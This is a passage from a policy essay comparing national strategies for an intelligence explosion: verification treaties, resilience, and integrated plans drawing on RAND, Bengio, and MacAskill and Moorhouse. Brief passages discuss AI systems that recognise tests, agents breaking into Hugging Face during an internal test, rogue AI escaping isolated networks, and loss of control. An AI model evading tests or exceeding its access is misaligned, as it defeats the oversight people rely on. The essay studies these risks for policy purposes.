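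Inspectors could also monitor the people with the skills to advance frontier AI, who Scher estimates number only in the tens of thousands. He thinks criminal penalties might cut total effort on this work to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. For catching secret projects, he considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective of the 28 methods he reviews. He points to an American programme that gives whistleblowers on financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties.

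Automated AI research would weaken this approach and make spying harder, because fewer people would take part in a secret project. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, any of whom might have reported a violation. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer ethical and legal objections than closely monitoring people. But inspectors could monitor only the data centres they knew about, and he considers hidden ones the hardest problem.

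### Hidden chips and better algorithms

An agreement can work without accounting for every chip, but any secret project must be too slow to overtake the rest of the world before others find it or the agreement achieves its purpose. The AI Futures Project calculates that, in Plan A, a country that hid the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors couldn't trace would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

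Better algorithms could shorten this considerably. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, then in less than four years the hidden 1.5% could do what the country's entire stock could do at the start. A single discovery could also bring a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven when it was introduced.

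*Introducing Plan A* suggests that governments could slow this progress with little sacrifice but might need authoritarian measures to stop it. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any agreement could prevent dangerous uses of AI forever. They see verification as a way to gain time for governments to understand new capabilities and use them for defence before they spread.

An open violation could be even faster than a secret one. A country with large data centres could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. If governments instead dismantled the chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to respond.

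### The cost of delay

Slower AI progress could mean that people die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. If a ten-year delay held back medical advances that would have saved 5 million lives a year, 50 million more people would die. But with 8 billion people alive, reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. On these figures, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

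Many experts think the risk is large enough to allow such a reduction. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. It is harder to know whether researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer.

Supporters of a halt and supporters of Plan A differ most on whether to rely on advanced AI to help solve alignment. Plan A depends on AI systems as capable as the best human researchers, which a halt at today's level would rule out. Scher and colleagues reply that such systems might not solve the problem quickly and might not be trustworthy. They would rather have people do the research, even if it took decades.

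Plan A would also give up fewer of AI's benefits. Its supporters expect extraordinary economic growth during the 2030s and possibly a cure for cancer by 2035, well before superintelligence. They still don't want the delay to last for centuries, because the world would remain exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that aligned AI might help prevent.

### Power over the limits

An agreement strong enough to stop superintelligence would give its enforcers considerable power. Governments would track chips, read code and question researchers, and could imprison those who did forbidden work. Scher warns that officials could use the same methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

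Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative to their agreement is worse. If a private company built superintelligence, they say, between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. Under the agreement, nobody would have it. This is a good reply to someone who expects a company to succeed soon, but less persuasive to anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off, since the new surveillance powers would take effect immediately.

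To limit how intrusive inspections are, Baker and colleagues recommend monitoring only very large amounts of compute and using technology that reveals whether a company has broken the rules but not its secrets. They also recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, especially if inspectors could disable chips remotely. These protections would be harder to keep in an agreement that also covered research, because small experiments would then matter too.

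Smaller countries would have little say under either plan. MIRI's draft gives authority to an executive council that begins with only the United States and China, on the grounds that fewer members could change the rules more quickly. In Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, but would have very little voting power.

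## The case for resilience and gradual adaptation

An agreement on AI needs the consent of rival governments, but a country can do much to protect itself on its own. Hospitals can patch their software, and power companies can stock spare equipment. Such measures build resilience, the capacity to absorb an attack or shock and recover from it.

People with very different expectations about AI support this policy. Some expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think existing institutions can cope if governments strengthen them. Others believe AGI may arrive soon and unsettle relations between states, but doubt that anyone can predict or steer its course.

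### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the gradual view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because both transformed society while people stayed in control of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption takes time even when methods improve suddenly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because their owners first had to reorganise the buildings and the work to suit production lines.

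Safety concerns slow adoption further. The company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was no help in warning doctors who hadn't yet noticed the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence. But they think their conclusions would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because most benefits and harms come from putting AI to use.

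This argument is less convincing for the companies that build AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI had only a modest effect on real software engineering, yet AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. These companies adopt AI much faster than hospitals do, and an intelligence explosion would begin inside them.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers can move quickly because they don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their security argument therefore depends on how well society can defend itself.

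They want most of that defence to be "downstream", in the systems an attacker would target. An AI model that writes an email about an unpaid invoice can't tell whether the user is an accountant or a thief. But an email filter can flag a suspicious sender, and a browser can block a fake website. These defences work no matter which model or person wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They estimate that such restrictions would delay wider access by a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones. Restrictions could also leave many products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw would affect them all. Similarly, malicious programs spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

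The main precedent Narayanan and Kapoor cite is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download one. Fuzzers helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. Defenders still struggled in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at similar risk unless governments help them prepare.

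However, a few months could matter more than this suggests. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the former US Navy secretary describes the advantage of being first to use AI on software flaws as "significant but perishable". If defenders have a new model three months before attackers do, they can repair many of the flaws it finds before anyone exploits them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, but they object to permanent controls, which they expect to become more intrusive as AI gets cheaper to build.

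Someone can reject the view that AI is just another tool and still accept much of the policy its proponents recommend. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that this view is deeply wrong, but also that because AI is so unusual, it would be especially dangerous to slow down defenders while attackers speed up.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy is meant for a world in which AGI might matter enormously. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and then retaliating, instead of launching at the first warning. In the 1950s, much of the American bomber force sat at a small number of bases that a surprise attack could have destroyed. Missiles in hardened silos and submarines later made it safer for leaders to wait.

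Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be similarly hard to knock out, and they want the United States to be able to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders with as many options as possible. They aren't trying to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

One reason for such caution is that a strategy of winning requires several things to go right. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the Rideout strategy, lists five: the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, they last, rivals don't attack beforehand, and society copes with the disruption. If each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five would be about 33% (0.8^5).

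Mueller had already described ways to protect an AI industry in his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Like Mazarr, he suggests hiding some facilities and keeping spare capacity, which could be in allied countries. A country can also intercept attacks and strengthen likely targets, which might mean protecting data centres from missiles and researchers from bribery or assassination. Mueller warns that most of the cost comes up front, and that an attacker can attack whatever remains unprotected.

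Protection also deters less when attacks take few resources. Suppose success is worth 100 times the resources a cyber attack takes. The attack is worth trying unless the defender can push the chance of success below 1%. Against such attacks, resilience is mainly valuable for limiting the damage.

The strategy also depends on spotting dangerous military uses of AI early enough to respond. The anonymous review argues that this is contradictory, because critics of sabotage, including those at RAND, doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI. Spotting a new weapon is often easier, since an army has to build, test and deploy it. But this hardly applies to cyber weapons, which a state can develop and store in secret.

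### Living with accidents

In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a case for resilience that applies even without an attack. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some complex systems because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are closely linked, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. AI agents act quickly and often operate inside such systems, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular part of life.

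In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. An AI agent with access to thousands of companies' systems could cause similar disruption through an ordinary mistake.

Jackson concludes that countries should care about the net benefit of AI, after subtracting the cost of accidents, misuse and social disruption. The first country to develop advanced AI would start benefiting earlier, but a more resilient country could eventually overtake it. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the winner's.

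The size of the effect depends on how much harm and disruption AI causes. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 points a year, and the runner-up starts three years after the leader.

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Time for the runner-up to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 90 | 90.5 | 540 years |
| **90** | 10 | 14.5 | About 7 years |
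| **103** | −3 | 2.15 | Already ahead when it starts |

A small advantage in resilience is therefore decisive only if AI does nearly as much harm as good. The calculation also assumes that both countries get the same benefits each year. If the leader used its three years to build far better AI, the runner-up might never catch up.

Jackson's advice is useful even if accidents turn out to do little damage. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces ten unwanted deliveries instead of ten thousand. It can also restrict which systems the agent can enter and keep a way to shut it off. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies said they had mature rules for governing autonomous agents.

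### What to protect and how long it takes

Software is the quickest thing to repair, but delays are still common. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. AI can find flaws and write repairs faster, but a repair protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and to support rewards for outsiders who report flaws in them.

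Medical defences take longer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine partnership, aims to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, about a third of the time it took for COVID-19. Even if it succeeds, people would have to rely on masks, clean air and isolation for the first three months. Governments can stockpile masks and improve ventilation without knowing which disease is coming. Many companies that make synthetic DNA already check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can require all of them to do so.

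Power companies can recover quickly from some attacks if they keep a way to work without computers. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. Jackson wants infrastructure operators to keep such manual controls, even though maintaining them alongside automation costs money. Physical damage is much harder to repair. Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order, and delivery can take two to four years, so a company needs to buy spares before an attack.

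Emergency services need a similar fallback for communications, such as radios that still work if the AI system managing their network fails. They also need clear legal powers. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but it may be unclear whether local officials can disconnect a data centre when an AI agent running there is disrupting the grid. Jackson recommends settling this in advance. Data-centre operators would also need a way to stop one customer's AI without shutting down everyone else's, which can be difficult because many customers share equipment.

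Armed forces must be able to give and receive orders after losing some of their systems. Mazarr calls this operating in "degraded modes" and combines it with a secure ability to retaliate. Some preparation is cheap. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. New equipment takes much longer to field. The US Navy ordered the first of its new missile submarines in 2020 and doesn't expect it to go on patrol until around 2030.

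Recovery plans can be ready in months, and they often determine how long a disruption lasts. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped out most of the shipping company Maersk's computer network. Staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days, but they needed a copy of the directory that controlled network access. The only one left was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the attack. A planned offline backup would have provided that copy without relying on luck.

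The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends bringing AI companies into the government's planning for cyber incidents. It also calls for regular exercises, a review after each incident, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about responding to AI incidents as they happen.

### If the acceleration is too fast

An intelligence explosion could make these timetables far too slow. Suppose a power company takes two years to install a new defence. At today's pace of progress, the defence will face attacks two years more advanced than those its designers knew about. If progress were ten times faster, it would face attacks that would otherwise have taken twenty years to develop.

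This is a good reason to favour defences that don't depend on predicting the attack. A mask can filter an engineered virus as well as a natural one, and a hand-operated switch has no software to hack. It is also a reason to start early on anything that takes years to manufacture, though neither approach helps much against a weapon nobody has imagined.

According to the anonymous review, if AI keeps improving itself, surviving the transition "may merely postpone strategic irrelevance" for the states that fall behind. Nuclear weapons might protect some of them, as Fearon argues, but most countries have none.

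The hardest case for resilience is an irreversible loss of control, because recovery requires people who are still able to act. Jackson sets aside extinction scenarios and says that resilience is no substitute for prevention. In an exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants thought a rogue AI that had spread widely might be nearly impossible to counter. They wanted a response plan and stronger infrastructure in place before such a crisis.

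Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this case deserves so much weight. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. But while the estimate was 2%, it was a good reason to watch the asteroid closely, and it would have been a good reason to prepare a way to deflect it if preparing had required several years.

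They also expect ordinary caution to catch a misaligned system. An organisation would try it on minor tasks first, and would never give more important work to a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly. This works when a system reveals its faults early, but less well when it can recognise a test or causes harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

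### Measures that help in any future

Supporters of resilience can reply that no other strategy is certain to handle the hardest case either, and that theirs is worthwhile even if the hardest case never happens. Spare transformers are useful after a storm, and better disease surveillance helps against natural epidemics. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six possible strategies and end with "no-regret" steps that a government could start with no matter which strategy it chose.

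Resilience also requires less information than the alternatives. A government that wants to sabotage a rival's project has to know the project exists, and one that signs a treaty has to check for cheating. Jackson points out that a country can often limit the damage from an AI incident without first finding out whether a person, a foreign state or an AI agent caused it.

A country can take these measures without any foreign government's agreement, though some could still alarm other governments. A stockpile of masks is unlikely to make anyone feel threatened, but China could see heavily protected American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. Protecting hospitals and power grids is therefore safer than protecting the AI industry itself.

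Some proposals would also help in one future but do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor support releasing open-weight models because this spreads power and gives more defenders access to AI, but they admit it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They distinguish this from measures they think would help in any case, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. For now, they would widen access cautiously and be ready to change course. This approach may not be enough, since a release can't be undone.

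The greater obstacle may be domestic. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* summarize society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track", but the 2026 essay describes the American government's efforts on resilience as underwhelming. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily.

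A private company may see little point in protecting itself if a careless supplier can still expose it to harm, and each company then waits for the others to act. Jackson recalls that researchers identified this problem after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Governments can get companies to act by setting common standards, and insurers can charge careless companies more.

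## The case for a comprehensive, integrated response

Racing, sabotage, treaties and resilience would each reduce some dangers of an intelligence explosion while leaving others unchanged or making them worse. Supporters of an integrated response therefore want a single plan that covers misuse, loss of control, concentrated power, conflict between states and social disruption. Many institutions could carry out the plan without a single agency in charge, as long as someone checks how each measure affects the dangers it isn't aimed at.

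Bengio argues that governments have to reduce these risks together, and that dealing with one but not the others could be "a monumental mistake". According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, similarly warned that progress against one risk of AGI could unintentionally make another worse.

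### The argument from interaction

Several authors have contributed to the argument, which runs as follows:

1. An intelligence explosion would bring several grave dangers within the same short period.
2. Measures against one danger would change the others, sometimes for the worse.
3. Some decisions during that period would be irreversible, and people couldn't leave all of them to wiser AI advisers later.
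4. Many safeguards take longer to build than the period would last.
5. Governments should therefore plan for the dangers together, and start before an explosion begins.

The case for combining the measures into one plan depends mainly on how much they interact. Some decisions cannot be reversed and some safeguards take a long time to put in place. These are reasons to start early, but a government could do that with five separate plans.

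As a simplified example, suppose an intelligence explosion brings a 10% risk of a major war and, independently, a 4% risk that a small group seizes power at home. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.96), or about 13.6%. Now suppose a new measure halves the risk of war but triples the risk of a seizure of power. A defence ministry that looked only at war would consider the measure a success, even though the combined risk would rise to 1 − (0.95 × 0.88), or 16.4%.

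The dangers might not all arrive at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people could use AI to seize power before AI could do so by itself, because a takeover is easier when AI helps people who already have some power. If the dangers came years apart, governments could deal with each in turn. A gap of a few months would help much less, since governments can take years to negotiate a treaty or reform an institution.

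In 26 RAND games about severe economic disruption from AI, participants considered how to get through a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse together. Sytsma's 2026 report on these *Infinite Potential* games collects the preparations they thought necessary. Such games help planners find gaps, but they can't show how likely the crises are.

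### How one safeguard can weaken another

A government that merged its leading AI companies into one national project could end the race between them, and it would have only one set of secrets to protect. But the merger would also remove competitors that could expose or counterbalance a leader who misused the technology. Bengio wants governments to have much more control over frontier AI, perhaps through partnerships with companies. He also proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries, under multilateral control, to spread the resulting power. A network would give thieves more places to attack, and the laboratories could race one another.

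Publishing all AI research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would make a secret monopoly harder to build but would also help attackers and reckless developers. Bengio would share only some research. General methods for testing whether a system is dangerous would help every country, while methods that make systems more capable could increase all the risks. Some research improves both safety and capability. For example, a safeguard that blocks harmful actions has to predict their consequences, and better prediction also makes an AI system more capable.

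MacAskill and Moorhouse want civil servants to have access to the best AI models, because a ministry using older tools would struggle to keep up with events. But Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power. A government could use AI for analysis while keeping people in posts where a refusal might stop a coup, such as military command. Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring government AI to follow the law and using AI tools to strengthen checks between branches of government.

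Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might have to run some of their automated AI research on isolated networks, so that a system can't escape or leak sensitive results. But isolation could also make it harder for outsiders to see what a company's leaders are asking the system to do. Independent auditors could reduce this danger by working inside the company, as nuclear regulators' inspectors do at power plants.

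Some measures help against several dangers. One is the model specification, a document in which a developer describes how its AI should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a good specification could make AI refuse to help with extreme power grabs, even legal ones. If outsiders could verify that a system followed its specification, rival governments could better predict its behavior, which might make a treaty easier to reach.

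It isn't always clear whether a measure will help or harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that faster progress on algorithms today could make an intelligence explosion less abrupt, because fewer software improvements would be left to find before compute ran short. But it would also make the explosion come sooner, and many people who fear one want to slow AI research now. Whether faster progress is better depends on how much governments would do with the extra time that slower progress would give them.

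### What can wait for better AI

A sceptic might say that only alignment needs work now, because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over regardless of any other preparation, while people could ask an aligned one to solve their remaining problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, there is less reason to spend heavily on searching for new drugs by hand. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late in the process, though they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

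Other problems could arise before superintelligence is available to help. If a small group used less advanced AI to take over a country, the group would probably also control any superintelligence the country built later, so nobody else could use it to restore the old constitution.

Some opportunities will also disappear. Governments are now developing norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones armies build later. The main treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with little change, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by around 2027. A bad rule could last just as long, which is a reason for caution. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest some rules for space could be temporary or take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins.

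People and institutions change slowly too. Presidents and chief executives usually serve for several years, so those in office when an intelligence explosion begins would probably make many of the decisions, with little time to learn the background. Bengio expects that the legal and institutional changes needed to stop anyone from misusing superintelligence could take years. If an explosion lasted only months, governments would need to have finished most of this work before it began.

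Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of controlling all the world's future wealth, and each values its share at the square root of its size, so that extra wealth matters less to a country that already has a lot. A guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, while an even chance of everything is worth only 0.5, so both should agree in advance to share. Once one country has won everything, sharing would reduce the value of its wealth from 1 to 0.71.

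Such a bargain would work only if the winner could be held to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it would be very hard to make such promises credible, although they think AI might help. The example also assumes that leaders care more about how much their country has than about being ahead of a rival.

Early work can also make later AI advice more useful. Procurement rules or data privacy concerns might prevent officials from using the best systems. Officials might also ignore good advice they dislike, or prefer an adviser that flatters them. Governments can approve secure systems and train staff now, and developers can set standards for honest advice.

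### Four proposals for a combined plan

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) offer criteria for judging policies. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever political values they hold now, and don't try to settle which values are right.

People disagree about whether governments should guarantee everyone an income. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50–75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. Even someone who cared only a little about poverty might support a guaranteed income at that price. This conclusion depends on that growth, which may not happen.

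The 12 criteria they derive this way include rapid but safe progress, a share of the benefits for everyone, humane treatment of any AI systems that can suffer, and the ability to make decisions quickly. They also want governments to be able to reconsider old principles. If an AI system could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, for instance, a person's consent would no longer show that the deal was fair. The law might then need to require that the person also have a qualified AI adviser.

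MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on improving decisions in general, because this would help even with problems nobody has foreseen. They want developers to build AI tools for forecasting and checking arguments, and voters, investors and journalists to favour responsible leaders. AI researchers could agree not to work for organisations that cross certain lines, but they would have to do so soon, because they would lose most of their influence once AI could do their jobs.

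They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, so that a series of modest advances doesn't hide it. Their example is AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26% for its own research in August 2026 measures something slightly different, but it suggests such a threshold might not be far away.

Chan and colleagues give policymakers three more specific priorities:

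- **Visibility:** Companies would report how much of their research AI systems do and how quickly their algorithms are improving. They would also report how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour.
- **Steering and constraint:** Governments would prepare ways to slow automated AI research, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also support safety research and neglected medical treatments through tax incentives, prizes or access to compute.
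- **Adaptation:** Governments would write emergency plans, build defences against misuse and protect checks on power. Citizens and civil society groups would have AI capable of detecting and challenging unlawful uses of AI.

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in September 2026, aims to secure American geopolitical advantage while ensuring that humanity survives with some control over its future. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, describes the strategy's four parts in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). The United States would develop a society in which people and AI can live together, and a security system that can monitor AI and verify agreements. It would also modernise its national security institutions and help citizens, companies and governments respond to crises.

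Another RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), explains why a society fit for AI and a security system would depend on each other. It argues that competing powers must be stable enough for people to build a society in which they keep meaningful control alongside AI.

| Proposal | Aim | Main parts | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bostrom and colleagues** | Criteria that people with different values can accept | Efficiency, distribution, treatment of new minds, decision-making | Which policies meet the criteria, and what to do when they conflict |
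| **MacAskill and Moorhouse** | Better decisions on a wide range of challenges | AI tools, prepared officials, responsible leaders, early rules for digital minds and space | How to manage military rivalry |
| **Chan and colleagues** | Readiness for a software-driven explosion | Visibility, steering and constraint, adaptation | Where to set thresholds, and when to slow research |
| **RAND's Freedom of Action** | American advantage and human survival with agency | Coexistence with AI, a security system, reformed institutions, capacity to respond | Which long-term strategy to choose |

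Chan and colleagues come closest to proposing a programme that a legislature could start on, but many of their measures are options to consider. Bostrom and colleagues consider the widest range of interests, including those of AI systems that might be conscious, but leave concrete policies to later research. Under any of these proposals, governments would still have to choose between racing, restraint and coercion, and RAND does the most to explain what that choice depends on.

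### RAND's seven strategies and five uncertainties

RAND describes seven possible American strategies in three families, which Clark summarises:

- **Coexistence:** Under *Dominance*, the United States leads AI development and suppresses rivals. Under *Co-Development*, it leads a group that includes China and builds safe superintelligence with shared compute and monitoring. *Preparedness* relies on informal coordination, independent testing and the ability to recover from accidents.
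- **Denial:** *Moratorium* means a verified global halt above certain thresholds. Under *Deterrence*, the United States stops its own frontier development and prevents foreign projects, destroying them if necessary. *Continuity of Society* is a last resort in which it builds scattered, self-sufficient settlements so that some people survive with control over their lives.
- **Acceleration:** The United States relies on markets and rapid development to make AI safer, on the assumption that restricting AI is more dangerous than building it.

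RAND's version of deterrence is much harsher than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which would let each state continue ordinary AI development.

The best strategy depends on five open questions. Clark's summary links some answers to a named strategy and others only to a general approach. For those others, the table lists the strategies that seem to fit best.

| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
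|---|---|---|
| **Is dangerous AI close?** | Moratorium or Preparedness | Acceleration |
| **Can people and advanced AI coexist?** | Co-Development, Preparedness or Acceleration | Moratorium, Deterrence or Continuity of Society |
| **Can countries cooperate on restraint?** | Co-Development or Moratorium | Deterrence, if restraint is still necessary |
| **Can one country gain a decisive advantage?** | Dominance, if the United States can keep its lead | Co-Development or Preparedness |
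| **Can technology controls suppress AI programmes?** | Deterrence becomes possible | Preparedness, or Continuity of Society if coexistence is impossible |

A government has to consider all five together. A moratorium looks attractive if dangerous AI is close and countries can cooperate on restraint. If they can't cooperate, and can't suppress one another's programmes either, Deterrence won't work and Preparedness is the main remaining choice, as long as people and advanced AI can coexist.

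New evidence could also support opposing strategies. Signs of an intelligence explosion might convince American leaders that dangerous AI was close, which would favour a moratorium, or that a decisive advantage was possible, which would favour Dominance. RAND's framework makes this conflict clear, but resolving it requires a judgement about which risk is greater.

The best response also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a forum post, suggests that cooperative development could work well if advanced AI is more than 20 years away, because researchers would have time to understand alignment better. With 5 to 20 years, there would still be time for cooperative development, but countries would need more sophisticated arrangements. If advanced AI is less than five years away and alignment is moderately difficult, the post favours either a strategic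 lead or a global moratorium. An intelligence explosion would therefore weaken the case for cooperative development unless countries had already agreed on how to cooperate.

### Whose security counts

A plan can't protect everyone equally if it starts with only one country's problems. Mitre's Senate testimony (2025), which shares its title with NSI's summary, offers American defence planners five problems as a test for their strategy:

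1. AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate.
2. It might shift the balance of power towards countries that adopt it well.
3. It could help people without expertise build dangerous weapons.
4. AI systems might act independently of human control.
5. The race for AGI could cause instability or war.

These problems cover foreign rivals, terrorists and AI systems, but none directly concerns a government or company using AI to take power at home. Bengio's list of threats does include damage to democracy and the rule of law. An official who relied only on Mitre's test might approve a secret national project that protected citizens from the country's enemies but not from their own leaders.

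National leaders also have to decide how much weight to give harm to foreigners. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) applies a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. An agent-neutral reason, such as the reason to prevent terrible suffering if you can, applies to everyone. An agent-relative reason, such as a president's duty to protect American citizens, depends on a person's role or relationships. Nagel thought that both kinds were legitimate and that reasoning couldn't remove the tension between them.

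Cibralic argues that leaders shouldn't simply weigh one kind against the other. The risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm to anyone should limit which strategies are permissible. Within that limit, leaders may favour their own citizens.

Suppose leaders rule out any strategy with more than a 2% risk of global catastrophe. Strategy A would bring their country great wealth but carries a 5% risk, while Strategy B would bring less wealth but carries a 1% risk. They would have to reject A, however large its benefits. They could still make B slightly better for their own citizens if doing so didn't increase the global risk.

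Every available strategy might exceed the limit, including doing nothing while a rival builds superintelligence. Leaders might then have to choose the least dangerous option. They could also be tempted to underestimate the risk of a strategy they already preferred, so independent estimates would be important.

The two kinds of duty often require the same actions, because Americans would suffer in a global catastrophe too. They are more likely to conflict when a country can shift danger onto others. For example, a government might move risky experiments abroad or sabotage a foreign data centre whose failure could cut off local hospitals.

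Bostrom and colleagues also raise a problem of fairness. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk of human extinction if an American company built superintelligence. They argue that she should also share the benefits if it goes well. More generally, people who impose risks on others should consider compensating them in advance, especially when compensation would be impossible after a disaster.

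Compensating someone for a risk doesn't give them a say in whether to take it. Plan A would give most countries money and access to AI but little voting power, and RAND's strategy explicitly seeks an American advantage. Bringing more countries into the decision would be fairer, but it could make an agreement slower to reach and easier to block.

### Too many priorities

A plan that covers everything may leave officials unsure what to do first. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting rules, inspections, treaties, war games, medical defences and many other measures, each of which needs staff and political support. Specialists might get more done if each group worked on a single problem. A public health agency, for example, can improve vaccine production without waiting for diplomats to agree on AI inspections.

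Supporters can reply that their argument suggests an order. Measures should come earlier if they take years to prepare or would work only before an explosion, and later if officials could introduce them quickly or if they could wait for better AI. Officials can also favour steps that help against several dangers without making others worse, much like the "no-regret" steps that Mazarr and Agachi recommend.

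Reporting on automated AI research does well on all these criteria. Without it, governments might not know when to slow development or activate an emergency plan. A detailed policy on nanotechnology would rank much lower. To rank the policies in between, officials would still have to compare risks that experts estimate very differently. They wouldn't need to coordinate every policy. The vaccine programme could go ahead by itself, while anything that gave the government more power over AI companies would need wider review.

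### The price of keeping options open

RAND's strategy might also help leaders avoid a hard choice. Suppose two strategies are equally likely to be right, and the right one is worth 100 points while the wrong one is worth nothing. A government that commits to one now can expect 50 points. If preparing both takes 20 points and later evidence identifies the right one 90% of the time, a government that prepares both can expect 90 − 20 = 70 points.

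An intelligence explosion could remove this advantage. If events moved so fast that the government had to decide while its evidence was only 60% reliable, it could expect 60 − 20 = 40 points, fewer than if it had committed at the start. Keeping options open is therefore valuable only if leaders will learn enough in time to choose between them.

Some choices also close off others. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* describes switching from a global moratorium to seeking a strategic advantage as infeasible. A country that prepared for both might not pursue either well. If the United States built the means for Dominance while offering China Co-Development, Chinese leaders might take the military preparations more seriously than the offer.

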